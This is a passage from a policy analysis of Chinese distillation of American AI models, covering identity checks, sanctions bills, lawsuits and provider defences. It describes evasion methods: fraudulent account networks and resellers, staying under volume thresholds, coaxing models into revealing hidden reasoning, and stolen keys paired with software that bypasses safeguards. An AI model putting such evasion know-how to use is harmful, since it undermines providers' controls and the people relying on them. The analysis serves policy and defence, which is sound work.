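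CNAS also proposes that FinCEN warn banks about payments connected with transfer stations. This would use checks that banks already carry out. FinCEN can't easily reach customers' payments to a station through WeChat or Alipay, but the station still has to pay for its American accounts. A bank should be able to see when thousands of those accounts share a few cards.

The November rule on remote access to advanced chips is the closest thing to a new KYC duty already in force. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. The rule looks at where a company is headquartered, which a data centre can check more easily than it can trace every shareholder, but this test could miss a company with Chinese owners and a headquarters in Dubai.

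| Proposal | Who triggers a check | Who would check | Who would get reports | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egan and Heim, 2023 | Customers using about as much computing as GPT-4's training | Providers of computing power | The government, through a new office at Commerce | Proposal |
| BIS, 2024 | Every foreign cloud customer | US cloud companies and their resellers | Commerce | Apparently never finalised |
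| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, 2026 | Left to guidance | Developers that choose to | Commerce, voluntarily | Passed a House committee |
| CNAS, 2026 | Business customers, under guidance | US developers by choice; foreign routing services under threat of listing | None required | Proposal |
| BIS, November 2026 | Customers with headquarters or a parent in China and certain other places, if they get "significant" computing | Chip exporters and, in practice, data centres | Commerce, through licence applications | In force |

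Identifying a customer also achieves little unless someone has to act on the result. A bank that discovers a customer is sanctioned must stop serving it. The House Homeland Security Committee notes that Zhipu is on the Entity List, but CNAS points out that Commerce has not treated API answers as controlled items. A provider that identified Zhipu as its customer might therefore be free to keep serving it. For now, KYC would mostly help developers enforce their own terms.

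### What companies already check

Since April 2025, OpenAI has required organisations to verify themselves before using some of its most advanced models through the API. Someone from the organisation submits a government identity document from a supported country, and each document can verify only one organisation every 90 days. This limit probably matters more than the document check, because anyone who wants thousands of verified accounts at once needs a separate document for each one.

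Anthropic began asking for a passport and a selfie in April 2026, according to Didit's *KYC in the LLM Era*, which attributes the change to the distillation campaigns Anthropic had disclosed two months earlier. This explanation is plausible, but Didit sells identity checks and offers little evidence for it beyond the timing.

The check did not prevent the largest campaign Anthropic has reported, which ran until 5 June and which Anthropic attributed to operators affiliated with Alibaba. Asking more customers for documents could fix the problem if Anthropic never asked those accounts for any, but it would achieve little if the accounts submitted documents and passed. Which of these happened is probably the most useful fact Anthropic could publish about KYC.

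Companies have gone further with the models most useful for hacking or biology, refusing access until they have approved the customer. Anthropic did this with Mythos 5. In August 2025, OpenAI announced a programme alongside GPT-5 that gives vetted life-science institutions a less restricted version of the model. It added a programme for cybersecurity work in February 2026. These programmes have few enough applicants that a reviewer can ask what a laboratory does, who runs it and why the standard model isn't good enough, but a company can't do this for every user of a general chatbot.

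### How many customers to check

Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, of which 24,000 are fraudulent, about as many as Anthropic reported in February. The provider checks every account, catching 95% of the fraudulent ones and wrongly flagging 1% of the honest ones, which would be a very good result.

The provider catches 22,800 fraudulent accounts but also flags 99,760 honest ones, so fewer than one in five flagged accounts is fraudulent. The check rarely misjudges an account, but it produces this many false flags because honest accounts outnumber fraudulent ones by more than 400 to one.

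Now suppose the provider checks only accounts whose volume is above a certain threshold. Of its 10 million accounts, 200,000 are above it, including 18,000 of the fraudulent ones. The second column of figures below shows the result. The third shows what happens if the distillers learn the threshold and reduce their use until only 2,000 of their accounts are above it.

| | Check everyone | Check busy accounts | Check busy accounts after distillers adapt |
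|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts checked | 10,000,000 | 200,000 | 184,000 |
| Fraudulent accounts caught | 22,800 | 17,100 | 1,900 |
| Honest customers flagged | 99,760 | 1,820 | 1,820 |
| Share of flags that are right | 19% | 90% | 51% |
| Fraudulent accounts missed | 1,200 | 6,900 | 22,100 |

A threshold greatly reduces both the harm to honest customers and the cost of checking. In 2024 BIS estimated that checking one new customer would take 20 minutes of a manager's time, or about $39. At that price, checking all 10 million accounts would cost $390 million, while checking only 200,000 would cost $7.8 million. Software can check customers for much less, but checking all of them would still cost about fifty times as much as checking 200,000.

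Distillers who stay below the line pay a price too, because they need more accounts to collect the same amount. The number they need is

$$N = \frac{Q}{T \times d}$$

where *Q* is the number of exchanges they want, *T* is the daily limit per account and *d* is the number of days. The campaign that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba had 28.8 million exchanges over 45 days. With a limit of 100 a day, 6,400 accounts would have been enough, so the operators could have carried on exactly as they did with their 25,000. A limit of 10 a day would have forced them to find 64,000 accounts, but a programmer with a coding agent can send ten requests before lunch.

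A volume limit on each account is either too loose to affect a patient distiller or tight enough to catch many honest customers. It would be better to apply the limit to the combined use of all accounts that share an owner, a payment card or a device, but the provider then needs to know something about the small accounts as well. A sensible compromise would be a light check on everyone, such as a working card and phone number, and a full check on linked accounts once their combined use becomes heavy.

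Providers can also set the threshold by capability and check everyone who wants the newest model. This suits the problem fairly well, since distillers such as MiniMax switch quickly to new models. But many honest customers want the newest model too, so the number of checks could rise sharply with every launch. Providers could reduce that number by asking for documents only when a customer wants to use the newest model at high volume.

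### Who checks, and how often

A rule that covered only developers would leave out cloud companies, which sell many of the same models. The 2024 proposal is a reasonable template because it put duties on both cloud companies and their resellers. It would help less with transfer stations, which have no reseller contract that Amazon could cancel.

Honest businesses also act as intermediaries between AI providers and users. If a company builds Claude into a legal research tool, Anthropic can check the company but has no direct contact with the lawyers who use the tool. Banks have a similar problem when they handle payments for another bank's customers, and they deal with it partly by examining that bank's procedures. AI providers could do the same with large customers and accept that small ones will sometimes give a distiller access. Requiring every app developer to collect its users' passports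 would be far more intrusive than the problem justifies.

A single check at sign-up would be the weakest version, because a person can pass it and then sell the account. Egan and Heim proposed that providers keep comparing what a customer does with what it said it would do. A small accounting firm, for example, should not suddenly need a million solutions to programming problems. Providers can notice much of this from volume and payment records. Looking at the requests themselves reveals more, but that is monitoring, which raises different privacy questions.

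### Bought identities and shell companies

A document check can correctly verify an account holder and still fail to identify who uses the account. For example, a student in Manila could pass the check with her own passport and face, then sell the login. CNAS warns that distillers can build an identity from purchased credentials. Credentials can also be stolen, as in Microsoft's 2024 lawsuit.

Even so, an identity check can make accounts more expensive. A distiller can create a new email address in seconds for almost nothing, but has to pay people to lend their passports, and each person can usually do it only a few times. A ban also hurts more if the distiller can't replace the account within minutes. How much this would slow a large campaign depends on the price of verified accounts. At $20 each, 25,000 accounts would cost $500,000, which a company that wants millions of dollars' worth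 of answers would probably pay. At $500 each, they would cost $12.5 million, and the company might prefer to generate its own data.

Shell companies are harder to deal with because they can hide an owner without forged documents. In an experiment published in 2012, the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as consultants and asked more than 3,700 firms around the world to set up untraceable companies. In nearly half of the replies, the firm did not ask for proper identification. Egan and Heim describe FinCEN's plan to require companies registered in the United States to report who controls them, starting in January 2024, but in March 2025 FinCEN exempted companies formed in the country. An AI provider that wants to know who controls a new Delaware company therefore still has to rely largely on what the company says.

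The usual 25% ownership test is also easy to evade. If five people each own 20% of a company, none of them is a beneficial owner under it, even if all five work for MiniMax. The "substantial control" test might still apply to them, but only if the provider learns who gives the orders.

A provider can ask a large corporate customer for financial statements, contracts and a video call with the directors, which a shell company will often struggle to produce. It won't do this for a customer that spends $50 a month. Shell companies are therefore more useful for hiding who is behind many small accounts than behind one large one, which is another reason to link related accounts.

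### Privacy, small firms and customers who leave

People ask chatbots about their health, marriages and politics. If the provider also holds a copy of their passport, a leak could be very damaging. In 2025 the chat service Discord said that hackers might have obtained, through one of its contractors, images of identity documents that about 70,000 users had sent to prove their age.

A compulsory check would also raise a constitutional question in the United States. The Supreme Court protected anonymous political leaflets in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* in 1995, and a law requiring everyone to show identification before using a chatbot would surely be challenged in court. The government might still win, since the Court let Texas require age checks on pornographic websites in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* in 2025. A company that chooses to require identification doesn't raise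 the same issue, because the First Amendment restricts only the government.

Privacy is a very strong objection to checking everyone but a much weaker one to checking businesses that buy large volumes, which already give their banks the same information and have little claim to anonymity. BIS also made some concessions to privacy in its 2024 proposal, leaving out national identification numbers after public comment and proposing that companies limit which employees could see the records.

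The cost of compliance would be negligible for Amazon but significant for a small company, such as a routing service with four employees. BIS expected a company to spend $9,440 designing its procedures. Its estimates for running, updating and certifying them total about $10,500 to $82,000 a year, excluding any work on foreign resellers. BIS considered exempting small firms but decided against it because attackers could use them instead. It proposed letting American resellers adopt their suppliers' procedures, which seems better than an exemption.

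Know-your-customer rules could also block researchers. A university laboratory may run thousands of automated queries to test a model's safety, which can look much like distillation on a provider's dashboard. Some academics work in countries whose documents the provider doesn't accept. A provider that checks identities should at least offer a quick appeal to a human. BIS wanted cloud companies to have a process for legitimate customers who fail verification, and a rule for models would need one even more because it would affect more people.

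Some customers would leave. Commenters warned Commerce in 2021 that foreigners might switch to non-American cloud services if the US government could restrict their accounts, and switching AI models is much easier than moving a company's servers. If 5% of the 10 million customers in the example gave up when asked for a passport, the provider would lose 500,000 customers to catch 22,800 fraudulent accounts. If it checked only the 200,000 busiest accounts, it would lose 10,000 customers at the same rate, though they would be among its best.

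Many customers who left over KYC checks would have a good alternative. The House Homeland Security Committee found that American businesses are adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, easy to customise and competitive with leading American systems. Downloading these models requires no identity check. Supporters of KYC can reasonably reply that most business customers already accept checks from banks and payment companies, and that a five-minute form is unlikely to affect which model they use. Nobody has measured how many customers would leave, but providers could find out by introducing the check in a few countries first.

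### Copying and use

KYC affects copying more than direct use because copying usually takes many more accounts. Suppose again that a check catches 95% of fraudulent applications, and that each attempt is independent. Someone who needs one account has a better than even chance of getting it within 14 attempts. Someone who needs 24,000 accounts should expect to make about 480,000 attempts, which the provider should notice.

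In reality the attempts would not be independent. An operator who finds a trick that fools the check can reuse it, so the 24,000th account may be no harder to open than the second. But once the provider discovers one account that used the trick, it can close all the others that did. A check therefore works best against copying if the provider keeps re-examining old accounts as it makes new discoveries.

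KYC would not stop every kind of copying. A Chinese developer could distil from an open-weight model, and a provider's checks wouldn't affect that. The developer could also buy a transfer station's logs, and the checks would hinder this only by making it harder for the station to get accounts.

A volume threshold is close to useless against direct use, because a hacker may need only one short session. Vetted access is much more promising here, because the hacker can't get the strongest model by opening another account. He would have to join an approved organisation, deceive the reviewers or steal an employee's login. But vetting also makes many honest defenders, especially at small companies, wait for approval or do without the strongest model.

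Identity records can still help after an attack. BIS justified its 2024 proposal partly by arguing that foreign hackers rent American servers and move on before the government can trace them. Names and payment details would give investigators somewhere to start, although a bought identity may lead them only to the person who sold it.

Checks on American accounts can't affect hackers who use models from elsewhere. In late September and early October 2026, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports that the House committees cite, the attacker used an open-source hacking tool from China that ran on a DeepSeek model.

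## Would naming and sanctioning the companies deter them?

At present, a Chinese developer whose false accounts are discovered loses little more than the accounts. Sanctions could do far more damage, but they would probably deter a developer only if it expected to avoid them by stopping the distillation. The US government has hardly tried this approach. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that no company had been added to the Entity List over distillation by mid-October 2026. There has been no sign of a listing or of Treasury sanctions since.

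### Laws that already apply

Wire fraud, the federal crime of using electronic communications to obtain money or property by deception, seems to fit quite well. A distiller lies about who and where it is, and gets answers the provider would otherwise have refused to sell. Paying full price doesn't help the distiller much, because the Supreme Court held in *Kousisis v. United States* (2025) that someone who lies to bring about a deal can be guilty of fraud without meaning to cause the victim a loss.

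Whether a model's answer is "property" is a harder question. In *Carpenter v. United States* (1987), the Supreme Court treated a newspaper's confidential business information as property, so prosecutors could argue that a model's hidden reasoning qualifies. That argument would be difficult to make for an ordinary answer, because the provider sells those to almost anyone.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act works best against people who use stolen credentials. It is harder to apply to a distiller who opens an account under a false name, because the provider authorised that account, even if only because of the lie. Maldonado thinks campaigns with thousands of fraudulent accounts probably violate the Act. Khawam, in Just Security, also considers it a more direct fit than trade secret law. But both doubt that prosecutors could reach defendants in China. An indictment would still have some effect,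 since an engineer facing charges could not travel safely to countries that extradite to the United States.

A trade secret claim would be hard to prove even if a model's answers counted as secret. Maldonado points out that the American company would have to connect the extracted outputs to its rival's abilities, and nobody has managed to measure roughly that. IAPS wants Congress to have companies identified as distillers "deemed" to have engaged in activity connected to significant trade secret theft. That would make it easier to use the sanctions in the 2022 intellectual property act, but it would assume that distillation involves trade secret theft, which is the point most in dispute.

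Breach of contract is easier to show, because the provider's terms plainly forbid training a competing model. But the provider has already been paid for its answers, so to win substantial damages it would have to prove lost sales. It would then have to collect from a company whose assets are mostly in China.

Microsoft's 2024 case against a network it calls Storm-2139, which resold stolen Azure OpenAI access, shows what a civil suit can achieve. The group collected customers' API keys, built software to bypass the safeguards, and sold access to people who made harmful images, including fake sexual images of celebrities. Microsoft sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and other laws, and a federal court in Virginia let it seize a website central to the operation. Microsoft said that members then started blaming one another. In February 2025 it named four defendants and said it was preparing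 criminal referrals.

The keys belonged to paying customers, so Microsoft could show unauthorised access without relying on its terms of service. An American court could also seize the defendants' website. A company suing a distiller that buys its own accounts and keeps the answers on servers in Hangzhou would have neither advantage. A similar suit could disrupt a reseller, but it couldn't retrieve the answers that the reseller's customers had already saved.

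Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told Congress in May 2025 that it should criminalize intentional distillation that breaches a provider's terms, according to Just Security. Such a law would settle some of the legal doubts, but prosecutors would still need a defendant they could arrest.

### The House bill

The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, H.R. 8283, avoids the courtroom problem by relying on export restrictions and sanctions. Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced it on 15 April 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43–0 a week later, according to IAPS.

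The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) defines a "model extraction attack" as unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to "replicate, develop, train, or improve" another model. The querying must also meet at least one of these conditions:

- It gets round access controls, identity checks or geographic limits.
- It uses fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorised credentials.
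- It breaks terms that specifically prohibit using the outputs to train or improve another model.

Meeting one condition is enough, so a company that signs up honestly but then trains on the answers in violation of the provider's terms has carried out an "attack". Officials may infer the purpose of the querying from its volume and timing, its concentration on particular skills, or coordination between accounts. Training that complies with the provider's terms is exempt.

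The bill is aimed at China but applies more widely. Its "entities of concern" include any foreign person or company that carries out such an attack, so a Swiss start-up that did so could qualify, but an American one could not.

The bill also covers "fraudulent account network providers", which knowingly help people in China get past location limits. A transfer station fits that definition even if all its customers are programmers using the models to fix bugs. But the assessment covers only *entities of concern* that run these networks. A reseller in Singapore that operates independently of China might therefore fall outside it, although Singapore is one of the two places where CNAS found the reselling software concentrated.

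Within 180 days of enactment, the government would have to determine who had carried out attacks, how they did it, whether foreign governments gave material assistance, and what the consequences were. The bill as introduced gave this job to the State Department, but the committee moved it to Commerce. The government would report to Congress 30 days later, update the report annually for three years, and publish an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List". The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimates the cost at $35 million through 2031, if Congress provides the money.

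The public list covers only attacks in "the past year". If the bill became law on 1 January 2027 and Commerce finished its assessment on the last permitted day, 30 June, the campaigns for which Anthropic has published counts would be too old to count. According to Anthropic, all of them, including the one it attributed to Alibaba, had ended by 5 June 2026. Commerce would need evidence of a more recent attack to list any of the companies Anthropic blamed for them.

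The Entity List provision would require the End-User Review Committee, the interagency panel that controls the list, to vote on entities whose attacks took place after the first assessment. But the vote is due only 30 days after the assessment is due, so the panel might have about a month of conduct to consider. Meanwhile, the president could block the property of any company identified in the first assessment, a much heavier penalty than listing. This looks like a drafting mistake, and it remained in the version Huizenga put forward in June. The provision would not remove the panel's existing power to list a company for earlier conduct.

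The 16 June version, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would have added the bill to the annual defence authorisation act as a new Division E. The House passed its defence bill on 22 July, and the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text negotiated between the two chambers on 8 December.

Division E of the final text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) is a State Department authorisation act. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report, lists three export-control bills that were included, which concern chips and the machines that make them. H.R. 8283 therefore seems to have been left out of the defence act, though a related provision could still be among the act's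 miscellaneous sections. If H.R. 8283 hasn't become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### How the Senate's BLADE Act differs

The U.S. Senate's *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (2026), or BLADE Act (S. 5252), has two Republican and two Democratic sponsors. It copies most of the House bill's definitions and uses the same 180-day assessment, but it is much harsher on the companies identified in it.

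| Provision | H.R. 8283 | BLADE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct covered | Extraction by querying | Extraction, without the reference to querying |
| Terms that count | The model owner's or an authorised provider's | The model owner's |
| Entity List | A panel votes on attacks after the first assessment | Commerce must add every entity identified, including for past attacks |
| Related companies | Affiliates, by 50% ownership | Subsidiaries, by 50% ownership |
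| Blocking sanctions | The president *may* impose them | The president *must* impose them |
| Way out | The president can decline to act | The president can waive either penalty after certifying that this is in the national interest and explaining why to Congress |
| Public attackers list | Published for up to five years | No end date |

The first difference could matter for a developer that buys saved answers from a transfer station. The House definition might not cover the developer, because it hasn't queried Claude itself, while the Senate's broader wording possibly would. But the House bill counts the terms of an authorised provider, such as a cloud company, and the BLADE Act doesn't.

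The larger disagreement is about whether sanctions should be automatic. In Just Security, Khawam prefers the House approach because it lets the president delay a penalty, attach conditions to it or trade it for a change in behaviour. That is a good argument if presidents use the power. But Commerce could already have listed DeepSeek or Moonshot for distillation, and apparently hasn't. A president who can choose whether to impose sanctions can easily end up not imposing them, especially when the US wants something else from China.

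Automatic penalties would also give officials who want to avoid a trade dispute a reason to identify fewer companies, because every company that Commerce identified would have to go on the Entity List and have its property blocked. The waiver in the BLADE Act reduces this problem, since a president could let Commerce name a company and then explain to Congress why he was waiving the penalties. That seems better than either full discretion or penalties without exceptions.

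### What happened when Commerce listed Zhipu

The US Commerce Department put Zhipu on the Entity List in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military through AI. If the agencies' September 2026 advisory is right, the listing did not stop the company from extracting outputs from American models.

A listing restricts exports of items such as chips, but Commerce has not ordinarily treated a model's answers as an item, so listing DeepSeek or Moonshot would not restrict their access to those answers. Commerce could try to close this gap by claiming that access to a model is an export, as it did with two Anthropic models in June, or Congress could pass the Remote Access Security Act.

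Even then, a distiller using false accounts would not apply for a licence. The restriction would mainly affect the American provider, which would have a legal duty as well as a commercial reason to keep Zhipu out. It might also make prosecution easier, because someone who deliberately obtained controlled access for a listed company would be breaking export law as well as the provider's terms.

Zhipu is an imperfect test of deterrence, because Commerce listed it for reasons other than distillation. The company had no reason to think it would be taken off the list if it stopped using Claude. And nobody knows how much better its models would have been if it could have bought American chips freely.

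A listing can take away a company's computing power. Khawam proposes a presumption that Commerce would deny export licences for DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, which would override the more lenient chip policy of January 2026. Losing all its overseas computing would be a serious penalty for Moonshot, which, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), expects its usual six months between major releases to stretch to a year or more if that happens.

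Khawam acknowledges that a listing alone would not deter Chinese developers, because they also rent computers abroad through intermediaries and carry their training data to clusters in Southeast Asia. He cites research by the risk intelligence company Kharon that found listed Chinese technology companies had set up new, unrestricted subsidiaries within weeks. To stop this, the Commerce Department issued a rule extending restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, but Washington suspended it until November 2026 as part of a trade truce.

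Taking away chips could also make distillation more attractive, since developers distil partly to save computing power.

### When would a penalty make a company stop?

A company has to compare the risk of sanctions if it continues with the risk if it stops. In a simple model, it stops when

$$(p_c - p_s)\,S > B$$

where *p_c* is the probability of sanctions if it continues, *p_s* is the probability if it stops, *S* is what the sanctions would cost it and *B* is what the outputs are worth.

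Suppose, with made-up numbers, that Moonshot values an American model's answers at $50 million and expects sanctions to cost it $500 million. If the chance of sanctions is 40% when it continues and 35% when it stops, stopping saves it an expected $25 million, so it continues. If stopping instead reduces the chance to 5%, with the same penalty, it saves an expected $175 million, so Moonshot should stop.

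Zhipu was close to the worst case for deterrence because it was already on the Entity List and would have gained very little by stopping. The BLADE Act has a milder version of this problem. It punishes past attacks, and a company that expects a penalty for 2026 whatever it does in 2027 has less reason to stop. The act's waiver could help if the president used it to reward companies that stopped. The House bill's odd Entity List provision would give companies a better incentive, since a company could avoid that particular vote by not distilling after the assessment.

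Washington would also have to recognise when a company had stopped its distillation campaigns. Khawam wants the government to offer relief in return for "verifiable commitments" to end them and dismantle the account networks. But if Moonshot's management ordered a halt, some of its engineers might still use Claude through a transfer station to fix their own code. The provider could mistake this for distillation, or miss a real campaign hidden in the same traffic. Either mistake would narrow the gap between a company's chance of being sanctioned if it continues and its chance if it stops.

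Naming a company may not be enough to deter it. If Kratsios is right, Moonshot distilled Fable 5 only a few months after Anthropic publicly accused it of distilling earlier models. An official list might have more effect because banks and business partners would take it as a sign of sanctions to come, but that effect would weaken if a few years passed without sanctions.

### What an emergency order would add

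An order under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) could block a foreign company's property and forbid Americans to do business with the company. The ban would cover payments, cloud contracts and investments as well as exports. An existing order on cyber-related sanctions might already cover some distillation, but Khawam wants a new one, partly because it could include penalties short of blocking everything a company owns.

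He proposes three stages. Commerce would first put DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on the Entity List. If they continued, the president would stop American cloud companies from renting them computing power for training, and would block the property of the resellers behind the false accounts. Executives and engineers directly involved could also face sanctions at this stage. In the last stage, the United States would impose full blocking sanctions on the developers and threaten foreign cloud companies that kept serving them.

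Blocking resellers before developers makes sense because hardly any legitimate American business depends on a transfer station. But small stations are cheap to replace, so sanctions would probably work better against a large one such as CloseAI, which lists Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent as clients. Those companies have international business to protect, and they might stop using CloseAI if supporting a blocked reseller could itself bring sanctions.

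The developers also differ in how much they have to lose. Alibaba has shares listed in New York and a cloud business that depends on foreign customers and suppliers. DeepSeek is privately owned and gives its best-known models away, so losing American customers would hurt it less. Maldonado worries that companies with state approval might treat sanctions as a normal part of doing business, and DeepSeek seems more likely to do so than Alibaba. Threatening foreign cloud companies may work better against DeepSeek than threatening its own property.

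### Objections to penalties

Both bills let private companies decide much of what counts as an attack. If OpenAI changes its terms to forbid a certain use of its answers in training, a foreign developer could become eligible for federal sanctions without Congress or any agency changing a rule. Johnson (2026), in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*, calls the question of who owns the data in AI systems "fraught". The bills avoid that question by letting contractual rights alone make a company a model's "owner". Congress could fix much of this by replacing the condition about terms of service with a requirement that the developer used false credentials or deliberately evaded access limits, which would still cover the campaigns that Anthropic described.

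Maldonado also fears that a badly written law could criminalise academic benchmarking. These bills do not create a crime of distillation, and someone who only measures a model's performance isn't training or improving another one. But officials can infer purpose from the pattern of queries, and they could mistake a foreign laboratory that sends a model 100,000 test questions for a distiller, because the two patterns are much the same. An explicit exemption for evaluation would help. Some members of Congress prefer to avoid penalties altogether. A bipartisan bill from October would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology develop guidance on distillation attacks (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*).

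The government could punish a company on weak evidence. Neither bill gives the accused company a hearing before it goes on the public list, and both prevent the government from publishing a provider's confidential information without permission. The government could therefore name a company without publishing the account records it relied on. The company would also have trouble challenging an Entity List decision, because the 2018 export control act exempts such decisions from the usual law on judicial review.

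Courts can be less deferential about other lists. In 2021 a federal judge temporarily blocked the Pentagon from treating the phone maker Xiaomi as a Chinese military company, finding the evidence inadequate, and the Pentagon soon dropped the designation. A similar defeat over distillation would embarrass the government and make later accusations less credible. The reports that H.R. 8283 requires should reduce this risk if they contain specific findings about each company, as Khawam hopes they will.

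China could retaliate, though probably not against Anthropic or OpenAI, which sell very little there. Khawam thinks restrictions on critical minerals are the greater danger, because the United States has little capacity to separate heavy rare earths. Beijing has already objected to measures milder than full blocking. In July it denounced the plan to put the three chip bills in the defence act, as Chow (2026) reports in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. China Daily published *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026) later that month. A shortage of rare earths could cost American manufacturers far more than distillation costs American AI companies, which is a strong reason to begin with resellers.

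Sanctions would also affect American businesses that use Chinese models. Cloud companies would have to screen customers and affiliates, and businesses that pay a blocked developer for hosting, licences or support would have to stop. Khawam accepts that firms that build products on Chinese open-weight models would face hard legal questions, and he recommends transition periods and general licences for them.

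Sanctions on Moonshot may affect a company that has already downloaded Kimi K3 less than one that pays Moonshot for access. Courts relied partly on IEEPA's exemption for "informational materials" when they blocked the first attempt to ban TikTok in 2020, but nobody knows whether a court would apply it to model weights. If one did, blocking sanctions could cut off Moonshot's income from American customers but leave those customers free to download its next model.

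## What can developers and agencies do by detection and shared warnings?

An AI company can make distillation less rewarding even when it doesn't know who the distiller is. It can watch for patterns of requests that honest customers rarely produce, hide the most useful part of the model's output, or alter the answers it sends to suspects. Anthropic reports that its latest measures have cut what distillers collect from Claude by around 90% or more. Companies could detect more distillation if they shared what they found, but their lawyers worry about antitrust and privacy law, and the government has yet to deliver most of the help it promised.

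### Spotting a campaign

In their September 2026 advisory, NSA, CISA and FBI first tell companies to look for unusual prompts, accounts, networks and behaviour. They single out subscriptions with unexpectedly heavy use, new accounts that go straight to maximum use, and traffic on the scale of a large business. According to the agencies, Chinese developers save money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams. A shared login can run near its limit day and night, without the breaks a single programmer would take for meals and sleep.

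Early detection lowers the value of copying by ending the collection before the distiller has everything it wants. The campaign that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba averaged 640,000 exchanges a day for 45 days. If Anthropic had stopped it after a week, the operators would have had about 4.5 million exchanges instead of 28.8 million. But distillers replace banned accounts, so the provider has to recognise the whole campaign when it resumes through new ones.

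Detection has a mixed record so far. Anthropic caught MiniMax before the company had released the model it was training, but MiniMax still made over 13 million exchanges. Google says it detected a campaign of 100,000 prompts in real time, though that campaign was less than 1% the size of MiniMax's. CNAS credits the companies' defences with finding the major campaigns, but takes the size of those campaigns as a sign that the defences aren't enough. These are also only the cases that the companies found and chose to report, and the number they missed is unknown.

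Detection burdens honest customers too. A start-up that runs thousands of automated jobs can look like a distiller, and a provider that searches for patterns across weeks has to keep customers' text for weeks. CNAS wants public guidance to leave out detailed detection methods because distillers could use them to avoid being caught. That is sensible, but it means outsiders can't check how often the methods flag the wrong people.

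### Hiding the reasoning

A provider can also make each answer less useful as training data, for example by hiding the chain of thought or replacing it with a summary. In Anthropic's test, a student model trained on summaries did noticeably worse than one trained on full reasoning, but a distiller can still train a usable model on them.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning, with activity going back to the first week of July. The operators manipulated their exchanges with the models to get at the reasoning, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into a database. A provider that hides reasoning therefore also has to stop the model from revealing it, which is harder than securing a file.

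On 12 October Anthropic reported "early evidence" that its newest defences had reduced the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes the company as saying that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. The two ranges are equivalent, but the second covers only reasoning, so a distiller might still be collecting as many ordinary answers as before.

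The difference between a 90% cut and a 99% cut is also larger than it looks. If MiniMax's campaign came to 130 to 325 billion tokens, as Lambert's assumptions imply, a 90% cut would have left it with 13 to 33 billion, at least twice Epoch AI's estimate of what DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1. A 99% cut would have left at most about half of DeepSeek's amount.

Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects, so the figure would overstate the reduction if some campaigns have learnt to avoid detection. Distillers may also have moved to another American provider, which would help Anthropic but do little for national security. Even so, a tenfold reduction would be much larger than any effect shown for sanctions or identity checks.

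Hidden reasoning is a nuisance for everyone else. A programmer who wants to know why a coding agent deleted the wrong file may get a summary that omits the step where it went wrong. Researchers who study how models reason have the same problem. But the provider at least treats all its customers alike, and they know that the full reasoning is withheld.

### Altering the answers

The advisory's second and more controversial recommendation is that companies "subtly alter" their responses to suspected distillers so that the copied data is worth less.

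One published method, antidistillation sampling, does this as the model chooses each word. A model normally picks its next token at random according to the probabilities it has calculated. The defence raises the chance of tokens that would be bad for a student to learn from. In simplified form, it picks token *y* with a probability proportional to

$$p(y)\,e^{\lambda h(y)}$$

where *p* is the model's ordinary probability, *h* is the estimated harm to a student trained on that token, and λ sets the strength of the defence. The provider estimates *h* with a small model of its own that stands in for the distiller's.

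In a made-up example, a model normally chooses a clear next step 70% of the time and a confusing one 30% of the time, and *h* is 0 for the clear step and 1 for the confusing one. Setting λ to 0 leaves these probabilities unchanged, while setting it to 1 lowers the chance of the clear step to 46%. The answer may still be correct, but it is less useful to learn from.

The defence also makes the teacher model's answers less accurate. In *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) at ETH Zurich tested it with small models and school maths problems. At settings that kept the teacher reasonably useful, it lowered the student's accuracy by about 40% and the teacher's by about 20%. No company could sell a frontier model with that much loss of accuracy, so a provider would have to reserve such a defence for users it suspects of distillation.

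The 40% figure also depends on the copier being fairly passive. Researchers have mostly tested these defences against someone who asks each question once and trains on whatever comes back. Libon and colleagues found that small, realistic changes to this assumption could reverse the conclusion about whether the defence works. They warn that a company or regulator relying on the original tests could get a false sense of security. There is some reason to worry about this, since the agencies say Chinese developers already run quality checks to detect defensive countermeasures.

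Some defences of this kind are already in use. According to Libon and colleagues, a leak of the source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, revealed that Anthropic's systems silently inserted fake tool descriptions into some sessions. These would presumably spoil any training data recorded from those sessions. It isn't known how well this worked or whether it ever confused an honest programmer.

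A watermark is a gentler alternative. The provider slightly favours certain words in a pattern that a statistical test can detect but readers won't notice. This doesn't reduce the value of a copied answer, but it could later help show that a rival had trained on the provider's text. It would be better evidence than a model calling itself Claude. However, watermarked answers also end up on the public web, where anyone can collect them innocently.

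### When the provider suspects the wrong customer

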